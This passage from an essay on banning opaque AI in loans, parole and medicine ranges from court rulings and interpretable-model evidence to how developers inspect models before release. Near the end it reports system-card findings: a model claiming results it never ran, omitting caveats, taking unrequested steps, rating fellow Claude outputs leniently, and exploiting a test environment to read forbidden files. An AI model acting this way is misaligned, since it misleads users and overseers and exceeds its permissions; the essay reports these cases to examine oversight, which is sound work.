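Predictions cannot be checked this way. The loan applicant can prove that she made her past payments, and she can redo the arithmetic if the bank uses a points score. But no document can show whether she would have repaid the new loan, or whether a prisoner would have committed more crimes if released. For such decisions, a strict version of the German rule would either exclude software or settle for checks on its inputs and method, which would again require an explanation.

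Some of the court's reasoning is specific to elections. Elections give a government its authority, so people cannot rely on that government to vouch for the result. An AI system that reads hospital scans does not raise this problem, and an independent regulator can test it. The court's concern about scale does apply to other AI systems. A fault in a widely used credit score affects more people than a biased loan officer at one branch, because it reaches customers at every bank that buys the score.

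The court's test for exceptions may be the most useful part of its ruling for other fields. It asked whether the machines served an interest about as important as the public's ability to check them, and whether officials could get the same benefit without giving up that check. A hospital could argue that an opaque scan reader finds tumours that doctors miss, and that no system people can understand does as well. A parole board that wants an opaque system to save staff time would have a much weaker case.

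### France's limit on self-learning algorithms

France has applied a related idea to ordinary government decisions. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, considered a data protection bill that let public authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators had challenged the bill, objecting that some algorithms can revise their own rules, so an authority might not know which rules it was applying.

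The Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC, but only because of its safeguards. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and describe the algorithm's main features on request. If describing them would reveal protected secrets, the authority may not decide by algorithm alone. People can appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone either.

The Council added that the authority must understand and control the system, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. It concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

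This is probably the closest that a constitutional court has come to the Lords' recommendation. But the ban is narrow, because many machine-learning models stop learning once they are in use and so do not revise their own rules. The duty to explain is potentially much broader. An authority that uses a fixed neural network and cannot say in detail how it treated a claimant seems to breach that duty.

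Both requirements apply only when the algorithm decides alone. An authority can avoid them by having an official sign off on each result, and the official may well approve whatever the system recommends. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had noted a broader French law of 2016, which covered public decisions made "on the basis of algorithmic processing" even if a human took part.

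The German rule also lets voters catch a faulty machine without anyone's help. Under the French rule, a claimant receives an explanation from the authority that refused her, but nothing in the decision gives her an independent way to check whether it is true. The same problem arises with private lenders, which the EU's Court of Justice required in 2025 to explain automated credit scores intelligibly.

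### People accept much that they cannot check

Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia told the House of Lords committee that people already use systems too complex to grasp as a whole, and deal with this by testing them in pieces. Passengers board aircraft without understanding how they fly, for example, and patients take drugs whose chemistry they could not follow. Other witnesses thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decisions, which can be just as impenetrable.

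The comparison with aircraft leaves out decisions that a person might want to contest, which most of the arguments above are about. An aircraft makes no such decision about a passenger. Crashes are also hard to miss, whereas wrongful refusals of loans or parole usually stay hidden, so people have better grounds for trusting aircraft engineers than for trusting a parole score.

A harder objection to answer is that human judgment is opaque too. A judge cannot report what went on in her brain, and her stated reasons may not be her real ones. Maclure replies that institutions compensate for the limits of individual minds by making judges hear both sides, write down their reasons and face appeals. Writing reasons can also change a decision, since a judge who cannot justify a sentence may reconsider it. A post-hoc explanation cannot have that effect because the model has already produced its output.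 Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, trace the demand for a right to explanation to this role of reason-giving in law, and see a persistent gap between what such a right requires and what machine learning can deliver.

Maclure's reply works better for courts than for other institutions. Many loan officers and recruiters give no reasons. Banning an opaque score would not help an applicant much if the bank replaced it with an employee who rejected her on a hunch. Vredenburgh accepts this, and applies the right to explanation to bureaucracies as well as to software. Restricting only AI would need further justification, such as the scale of its errors.

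Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that supporters of such a right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable uses of natural and social science, without good grounds for the difference. Governments set pollution limits, for instance, using models that few citizens could follow. One possible reason for the difference is that a pollution limit applies to everyone, so scientists and campaigners can contest it on everyone's behalf, whereas a refused claimant may be the only person with a reason to look into her case.

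### From a right to an explanation to a ban

A right to an explanation would not by itself justify banning every system that cannot provide one. Karlan and Kugelberg doubt that the right exists in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want. If the aim is to prevent discrimination, for example, an audit of thousands of decisions may reveal more of it than thousands of individual explanations would.

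Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from automated systems, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Supporters of a ban could accept that these explanations are hard to extract but conclude that an organisation should use another system if its current one cannot provide what it owes people. Legal systems already reason this way about trials. If a state cannot give a defendant a fair hearing, it may not punish him, however difficult the hearing is to provide.

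That reply depends on how much is lost by switching. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that the loss can be large when nobody can state the criteria for a good decision in advance and decision-makers have to discover them. Hiring for an unusual job is a plausible example. In such cases, they argue, both humans and AI must give up some accuracy to provide explanations that are true and independently checkable. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right on its own. Where people are still owed a detailed explanation, the reasons are legality, fairness and trust.

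The argument that a ban would sacrifice accuracy is weakest for decisions that are supposed to follow stated rules. The law sets the criteria for benefits, so a benefits office is not meant to work out for itself who deserves support. If the office uses a model that does better by relying on criteria nobody can state, it has arguably stopped applying the law. A ban therefore sacrifices less accuracy, and is easier to justify, when an official is deciding what someone is legally entitled to.

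Human review may also be a milder remedy than a ban. If the loan applicant can have a person reconsider her case from scratch and give reasons, she gets most of what an explanation of the model would have given her. This works only if the reviewer is willing to depart from the score. A reviewer who sees the score but cannot assess it may simply repeat it, leaving the applicant with the same unexplained decision.

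Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. That claim is partly empirical, and it is hard to test. When no explanation is given, these cases stay hidden, so few will be known however many there are.

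## The case for allowing only models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should use models they can read rather than demand explanations of opaque ones. If a court or a hospital adds a second program to explain a model that nobody can follow, it has two models to check instead of one. The explanation is also sure to be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it.

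Rudin also points out that decision-makers often know things a model leaves out. COMPAS, a secret risk score used in US courts, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know this. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a man in Florida who was charged with kidnapping, had no earlier offences and got the lowest possible risk score. A judge who could read the formula would see that it leaves out the seriousness of the charge.

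### Rudin's proposed rules

In a 2019 journal article, Rudin offers legislators two rules to consider. The first would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". Selling one anyway could count as a form of false advertising. The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The organisation could still use the opaque model, but it would have had to try interpretable methods, and outsiders could judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability.

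In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a later statement to the US Senate, Rudin proposes a firmer ban and does not repeat the reporting duty. She would bar black boxes from decisions that seriously affect a person's life, unless "no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed" for the job. The ban would cover at least bail and parole, home loans and many health-care decisions. She would also exempt models that are 100% accurate and cases where people can easily check the result.

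If the rule applies only when a readable model "exists", a company could comply by never looking for one and hoping that nobody else had built one. Changing "exists" to "can be constructed" removes that loophole, but a regulator must then decide what someone could build. The reporting duty would have supplied some of the evidence for that decision, so it is odd that the Senate statement leaves it out. In that statement, Rudin does ask for careful tests of high-stakes algorithms, with public results, but testing the opaque model alone would not show whether a readable one could match it.

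### A three-rule list beside COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a short rule list for predicting rearrest, which uses only age, sex and earlier offences. It predicts an arrest for a man of 22 with two earlier offences, as it does for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three. At 24, with the same record, he would match no rule, and the list would predict no arrest. The list also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with a clean record. A man of 19 with no record can see that his age and sex are the entire reason, and his lawyer can argue that a court should hold neither against him. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, tried to make that argument about the use of sex in COMPAS, but failed because the company would not reveal how the score weighted it.

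The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer found it by searching past cases for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If someone sets it at 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

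*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared its readable rule lists with COMPAS, a secret model, on records from Broward County, Florida. A COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 counted as a prediction of reoffending. Over ten rounds of testing, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between rounds. Both wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people.

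This comparison is weak evidence about machine learning, since experts designed COMPAS by hand. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a better test, with readable and opaque models trained on data from Florida and Kentucky for six types of crime and two time spans. The opaque models did not do significantly better on any of the twelve problems. Models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other, so a one-page score still needs local data and regular updates. Rudin co-wrote both studies.

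### A wrong answer on a COMPAS form

Glenn Rodríguez went to prison in New York for taking part, at sixteen, in a robbery that left a man dead. When he applied for parole twenty-six years later, in July 2016, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The board refused, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. According to Washington Monthly, the evaluator had wrongly ticked "yes" for question 19 on the COMPAS form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

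Rodríguez could see the wrong answer, but he could not tell whether it had affected his score, because the weights were secret. He worked it out by comparing forms with other prisoners. One had the same answers as he did except on question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 after his "yes" was changed to "no". A prison official agreed that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody reran the assessment, and he went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score. The board released him that May, as The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports. With the formula, he could have shown the effect of the mistake in a few minutes.

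A typing error could go unnoticed even more easily, since most prisoners have no similar cases to compare with their own. If staff mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 3% of forms for the short rule list would contain a mistake. COMPAS has 137 inputs by Rudin and colleagues' count, so about 75% of its forms would contain one (1 − 0.99¹³⁷). Rudin and colleagues also found people with long or serious records and very low COMPAS scores. They suspect wrong or missing entries but can't confirm this without the formula.

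People still have to check a simple score for errors, though. Rudin and colleagues mention a case in California in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The defendant went free before his trial and killed a bystander. The mistake was in his favour, so he had no reason to report it, and evidently no official checked.

Rodríguez's case also supports a milder remedy than Rudin's. He lost because the company kept its weights secret, and a law requiring it to publish them would have helped him without banning anything. A simple model has the further advantage of fewer entries to get wrong and fewer calculations to redo.

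### A right to a glass box

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett, a law professor at Duke, and Rudin (2024) make a legal version of this argument for criminal cases. They argue that any AI used in a prosecution should be a "glass box", a system that people can fully interpret, so that judges, jurors and lawyers on both sides can understand it. The government would have to justify any exception with strong evidence. Garrett and Rudin do not assume that courts should use AI at all.

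Supporters rely partly on defendants' constitutional rights to a fair trial and equal protection, and partly on the empirical question of whether secrecy or complexity improves performance. Judges have let companies keep their software secret on the assumption that it does. If it doesn't, the government has little justification for limiting the defendant's rights. Criminal records are also full of errors, which lawyers can find only if they can see how the system uses the data.

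Their main example is software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code. Problems with the software's accuracy became known, and the city stopped using it. In 2019 a New York trial judge found that relying on such evidence was an error, and noted estimates that the software might reach a wrong conclusion more than half the time for mixtures of four or more people. A Pennsylvania court had refused to let independent scientists review similar software, reasoning that nobody could sell it if it were available for free.

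This is good evidence for letting defence experts inspect the code, but weaker evidence for models that jurors can read, because experts found the problems. The glass-box rule also extends beyond Rudin's examples of tabular data (data that fits in a spreadsheet) to face recognition, for which nobody has a one-page model.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin's ban would not reduce accuracy if readable models perform as well as the ones it rules out, and for tabular data the recent evidence mostly supports her. Much of it concerns the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers developed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that this model adds up a separate contribution from each input. A bank could plot one curve for income and another for debt, read a customer's points off each, and add them. The model is usually compared with boosted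 trees, which combine so many small decision trees that nobody can follow how they reach a result.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who has the disease, above a random negative one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The explainable boosting machine, which is readable, averaged 0.9188, no worse than two kinds of boosted trees that are harder to read, which averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. Two more compact models, which are easier still to read, scored about 0.01 lower, at 0.9105 and 0.9048.

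A second comparison from 2026, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, gives a similar result for heart disease. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the best opaque model 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the best opaque model took 19 minutes.

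*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, including yes-or-no ones. A regulator therefore cannot approve a single method and expect it to do well everywhere. In *XNNTab* (2025), a new kind of interpretable neural network beat older readable models on nearly all datasets but fell slightly behind boosted trees on one. A company that tries only an older readable model may wrongly conclude that readability requires giving up a lot of accuracy.

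Rudin explains the near-ties by arguing that when outcomes are uncertain, as with reoffending, many different models predict about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She also argues that tests on a fixed dataset understate the value of reading a model. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The large gains came when the team read the models, noticed faults in the data and fixed them.

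Rudin accepts that complicated models bring major gains for images, speech and text. A photograph either contains a chair or doesn't, and she expects a good classifier to be right more than 99% of the time, but no formula can remove the uncertainty about whether a prisoner will reoffend.

For images, Rudin proposes networks that show part of their reasoning. One identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical examples from its training data and adding up the similarity scores. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on. The result is promising, but accuracy on bird photographs is weak evidence for a rule about hospital scans. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a doctor could see that it matched a shadow on a scan to a known tumour, but not why it rated the two as similar.

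Even just seeing which information a model uses could be useful. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine, not the patient's condition. She thinks an interpretable model would have revealed this, though she concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too.

### How limiting lenders to simple models can backfire

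Regulators may have aims that tests of accuracy don't measure. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that limiting lenders to simple models can leave a regulator worse off by its own standards.

In their set-up, a lender chooses a scoring formula and wants accurate predictions. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups. The regulator cannot understand a complicated formula, but it can see a summary of how the scores vary with a few chosen variables. It can allow only simple weighted sums of a few variables, which it can read and dictate in full, or it can allow any formula and dictate only what the summary must look like, leaving the lender to choose the rest.

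Call the lender's ideal score for a customer L and the regulator's ideal score R. If they disagree about what the score should be, allowing complicated formulas is better for the regulator exactly when

min average (L − R − s)² < min average (R − t)²

where *s* and *t* are weighted sums of the few variables, chosen to fit as well as possible. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is what the regulator loses by squeezing its own ideal score into a simple formula.

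Suppose, for illustration, that the simple formula misses the regulator's ideal by 0.02. If the two parties disagree only about how to treat one type of loan, and the summary covers it, the left side might be 0.001, and the regulator should allow complicated models. If their disagreement is spread over hundreds of variables, the left side might be 0.03, and the regulator should insist on simple ones. It should also insist on simple models if the simple formula misses by almost nothing, say 0.0005. Rudin's rule is written for that last case, so the theorem and the rule conflict less than they first appear to.

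Blattner and colleagues then tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables each. With no restrictions, a lender using boosted trees had a mean squared error of 0.093 and approved majority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A simple model with five variables cut that gap to 1.8 points, but its error rose to 0.110. Boosted trees with a well-chosen constraint on the summary were both fairer and more accurate than the simple model by these measures, with a gap of almost zero and an error of 0.103.

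Five variables is a severe limit, however. An ordinary logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, had an error of 0.0955 when it used all 518 variables. That recovers almost nine-tenths of the accuracy that the five-variable model lost, so most of the loss came from discarding information rather than from using a simple formula. This gives Rudin's position some support, but not much, since nobody will read 518 weights. The main result also held with ten and twenty variables.

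The same data show why a law would have to define "equally accurate". In the heart-disease study, the researchers decided in advance to disregard AUC gaps of up to 0.005. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8626. One version of boosted trees scored 0.8672, a gap of 0.0046, and another scored 0.8680, a gap of 0.0054. If the law used 0.005 as a simple cut-off, a lender with similar results could keep its black box or lose it depending on which version it submitted.

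### Weighing lost accuracy against corrected mistakes

Blattner and colleagues do not model customers who find mistakes in their files. A comparison of readable and complex models should also count the errors these customers get corrected. If a readable model is one percentage point less accurate, it makes 1,000 more errors over 100,000 decisions, so its readability has to lead to at least 1,000 more corrections to make up the difference.

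Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 files contain a wrong entry, and that 2,000 of those entries lead to a wrong decision. If the model is readable and half of the people affected get the mistake corrected, that removes 1,000 errors, which exactly offsets the 1,000 extra errors the readable model makes by being one percentage point less accurate. But people can also recognise a false record under an opaque model. If 300 of the 1,000 would have got a correction anyway, the readable model removes only 700 more errors than the opaque one, too few to make up for its lower accuracy. If it were only a tenth of a point less accurate, it would make just 100 extra errors, and the 700 corrections would far outweigh them.

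The result depends heavily on how many people check the decisions made about them and get those decisions changed. People may not read a published formula, and those who benefit from a mistake will rarely report it. The AUC gaps above cannot be used directly in this calculation, because AUC measures how well a model ranks people, not how many decisions it gets wrong.

Rudin's rule avoids most of this difficulty because it applies only where the readable model is equally accurate. Every extra correction is then a gain. Those who would accept some loss of accuracy, as the House of Lords committee was willing to do in safety-critical settings, need to weigh that loss against the extra corrections.

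### Who can read a readable model

Rudin says that interpretability can have no single definition, and that a model usually counts as interpretable if its form makes it useful "to someone", who may be an expert. The 2HELPS2B score, which her lab developed with neurologists, gives critically ill patients points for patterns in their brain activity and converts the total into a risk of seizure. A patient's daughter could add up the points but could not tell whether the doctor had read the patterns correctly.

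Length can also make a model hard to read. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, give or take two. A points score with five entries fits within that limit. A model with forty terms is "sparse" compared with one with 500, and a bank's analyst could work through it, but most borrowers could not say how the terms combine. An explainable boosting machine with forty inputs has at least forty curves. If the bank printed the calculation for her, a customer could still check her own total line by line, which an opaque model would not allow, but she would not learn how the bank treats people in general.

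Rudin suggests a way round this for refusals. A bank could use a long list of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan, and show a refused customer only one rule that applied to her, which might be a recent missed payment together with a high share of late accounts. This would be a true and sufficient reason, however many other rules there were. It could still mislead her about what to do next, because if three rules applied and the bank showed her one, she could fix that problem and be refused again.

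A ban on opaque models would therefore not be enough to give lay people explanations they can assess. It would guarantee that a true explanation exists and that an adviser could work through it. Garrett and Rudin's version requires more, since jurors are lay people. A forty-curve model that satisfies Rudin's rule might well fail theirs.

### Tasks that no readable model can do

No points score can read a letter or summarise a medical file. For such tasks, Rudin's rule permits an opaque model, because nobody can build an equally accurate readable one. The rule would then place the fewest restrictions on the systems that are hardest to understand. A lender could exploit this by adding applicants' emails to its data. If a language model used them to predict slightly better than any points score, the lender could claim that no readable model does the same job.

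The position does allow the work to be divided here. With 2HELPS2B, neurologists interpret the raw brain signals, and a readable score converts their findings into a risk. A bank could similarly have a language model list an applicant's missed payments from her statements, let her correct the list, and then apply a published points score. She would not need to understand the language model, because she could check its output against her own records. This fits Rudin's exception for results that people can easily check.

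It works less well when the affected person cannot check the intermediate findings, such as a shadow on a scan, or when the decision depends on something nobody can list. For criminal cases, Garrett and Rudin take the stricter view that the court should decide without AI if the government can offer neither a glass box nor strong evidence for doing without one.

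## The case that interpretability tools and expert review are enough

A ban on opaque models is hardest to defend for work that no readable model can do, such as analyzing scans. Others would allow opaque models for this work if qualified reviewers examine them first. They argue that only a competent reviewer needs to be able to assess an explanation, and that the affected person can rely on that reviewer.

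People already trust expert review of aircraft and medicines. They have good reason to if trained reviewers have examined the product, had access to the test data, and could have kept it off the market.

Expert review could also help the refused loan applicant, who sees only her own case. A reviewer with access to the bank's model can run it on thousands of files, changing one entry at a time, to find out whether it favours men over women with the same income and job. The reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement, so the bank can't refuse access by citing trade secrets.

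### Amodei's case for better tools

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats AI's opacity as an obstacle that research can remove. He writes that companies avoid AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they cannot set limits on its errors, and a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage lending, the law is also an obstacle because it requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He wants a "brain scan" for AI that would very probably detect a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie. Developers could then correct a fault and scan the model again.

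In 2025 this was still some way off. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized Claude model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found about 3% at most. He bet that the scan would become reliable within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. There was some early evidence that the tools could help. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model, and several of the teams looking for it found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

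Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred to make companies disclose how they test their models. But if a regulator cannot define an adequate scan, it also cannot judge whether a bank's scan was good enough. The essay is therefore a better argument for funding the research than for letting opaque models into mortgage lending now. Amodei also acknowledges a commercial interest, as Anthropic hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage in industries that need explanations.

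### The FDA's rule for software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, already applies a rule based on expert review. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it interprets that exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

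1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a test result in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

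A program that flags tumours on scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device however good its explanations are. Explanations affect whether software is a device only if it meets the three criteria that don't concern explanations.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. The FDA accepts machine learning in such software and does not expect the doctor to follow the whole calculation.

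Two of the agency's examples show which programs it treats as devices. Both programs rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. One ranks cancer drugs, identifies the full study reports, and shows the doctor which studies best match the patient, so it is not a device. The other ranks depression treatments but provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches, so it is a device.

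A third program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, also fails. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but does not adequately disclose which data it uses from the patient's record or which variables most influenced its recommendation. The doctor cannot tell whether the developer tested it on separate cases, or whether the results would hold for her patients.

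Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much information it discloses, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same program if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours. The agency treats them differently because of automation bias, its term for overreliance, which gets worse when people are in a hurry. This bias can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared.

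Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device regardless of what it explains, because the exclusion covers only advice to health professionals. For example, a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes is a device even if every user can check its arithmetic.

An opaque program can reach patients legally even if it counts as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes two categories of this software, one exempt and one that the FDA regulates. Roughly speaking, doctors can check the recommendations of exempt software, and the agency can check the regulated products. The maker of a device may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements for some software.

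The 2026 guidance relies more on the doctor than the 2022 version did. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists among the main changes a greater tolerance for software that makes a single recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the update as a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without prior FDA review.

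This role is demanding for doctors, most of whom are lay people in machine learning. A doctor can judge whether a study fits her patient, but she can't tell whether the "key variables" on her screen are the ones the model used, and the FDA's recommendations don't include a test for this. The criterion also concerns what the software enables her to do, but on a busy day she may never open the study reports.

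### How financial supervisors handle models that nobody can explain

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) examines how financial supervisors deal with the same problem. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. The paper reviews guidance on managing the risks of models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Most of this guidance does not mention explainability, but it is hard to follow unless someone understands the model. Developers must document a model's assumptions and limits, and people who did not build the model must validate it. Under many of the guidelines, senior managers should also understand the model well enough to challenge it.

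Banks struggle to meet these requirements when they buy a model from another company. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's financial conduct regulator, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it, while American guidance lets banks rely more on comparing the model's results with benchmarks and testing how its output changes with its inputs.

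Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could sometimes let a bank use a model that cannot be explained well enough. The bank might first have to justify choosing it over a simpler model by comparing their performance in various scenarios. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, and falls only slightly short of the explainability standard, the supervisor could grant a waiver. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and an automatic cut-off for extreme situations. If the model's failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using it quickly. A supervisor who grants this waiver relies largely on test results rather than on anyone's understanding of the model.

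The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses, since a model that understates the risk lets the bank hold less capital. Supervisors could allow opaque models only for certain types of loan or impose a stricter "output floor". Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million of capital for a group of loans and the bank's opaque model calculates €55 million. With a floor of 80%, the bank would still need €80 million. The floor limits the damage if the model is wrong, and nobody has to understand the model to apply it. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a parole decision, because the only outcomes are release and continued imprisonment.

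These rules also protect banks better than they protect borrowers. A bank may fail if its model approves too many people who don't repay, but it loses only the profit on one loan when the model wrongly refuses a reliable customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the existing guidelines do not explicitly cover firms' responsibilities to the customers affected by a model, and want regulators to add this. Until then, a refused applicant cannot assume that the people who checked the bank's model looked for the kind of mistake that affected her.

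### What has to be true besides the tools existing

Suppose a hospital wants to use an opaque model and argues that interpretability tools now exist for models of that type. That is not enough to justify using it. Four other things have to be true:

- The tool works on this model, in the form in which the hospital will use it.
- The tool's findings are faithful.
- Someone competent and independent applied the tool.
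- A bad finding could have stopped the release.

Even if these four claims were independent and each 90% likely, the chance of all four being true would be only about 66% (0.9⁴).

AI developers' reports are a good place to test these conditions because developers have the fullest access to their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports the company's pre-release tests. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use, and Mythos is available only to vetted users.

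Anthropic's researchers wanted evidence about the model that did not depend on its written reasoning. They used a tool that describes, in ordinary language, the model's internal activity at one point in a text. A Claude-based AI investigator used the tool to reread conversations that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning. It looked for places where the internal activity did not match, or went beyond, what the model had written. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them.

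The review found ten patterns of behaviour. In one, the model left out a caveat even though its internal activity suggested the caveat was important. In another, it took a consequential step the user had not requested, while its internal activity represented the user as having approved it. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, meaning a serious conflict between the model's behaviour and its developers' intentions.

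### Whether the tool works on the model in use

All the internal readings came from an early snapshot of the model that Anthropic saved before training finished. They may still be informative, as tests on a prototype often are, but someone would have to show that later training did not change the behaviour in question.

The product also contains more than one model. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older Claude model can take over. In Anthropic's tests of this fallback, blocked biology questions went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had examined Opus 5 with the same kind of tool, but a hospital that read only the findings for Fable would miss those for the other model its staff were using.

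A review of a model's general behaviour may also provide little evidence about a particular use. Anthropic was looking for signs of deception and other misconduct, not for unfair treatment of loan applicants. A bank that used Claude to assess customers would need to examine it with the bank's own instructions and data.

### Whether the findings are faithful

Researchers could check one of the tool's readings against the facts. The model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two strategies, and reported that the second won decisively in its runs. The tool's reading of the model's internal activity was that it "never actually ran it in the session", which was correct because the model could not run code in that session.

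Other readings are harder to confirm. In a simulated conversation spread over many months, the model gave sensible support to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example", which suggests that the model was treating it as a graded exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the conversation was a role-play or a test. This partly supports the reading, but there is no independent record to check it against.

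When a model refuses a loan applicant, the bank usually has no separate record of why. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list unfaithful explanations among the known weaknesses of existing methods, so the bank cannot assume that a plausible explanation is true.

### Whether someone competent and independent applied the tool

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and used Claude both to investigate the conversations and to sort the findings. In the same document, it reports that Mythos 5.1 rated bad behaviour 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told that another Claude had produced it. The difference is small, but it is a reason to want a reviewer that isn't a Claude model.

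Input from outside testers contributed to the decision to launch. One tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it. This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems when they have access to the model, but Anthropic itself analyzed the model's internal activity.

Most outsiders have only the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's reports with those of OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they are. The analysts did not set out to evaluate the models directly. Such a review can show that a developer has left something out but not whether a reported finding is correct.

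Independent reviewers may also lack the necessary skills. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that financial authorities will have to train their staff to understand what firms submit. They expect this to be difficult because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand.

### Whether a bad finding could have stopped the release

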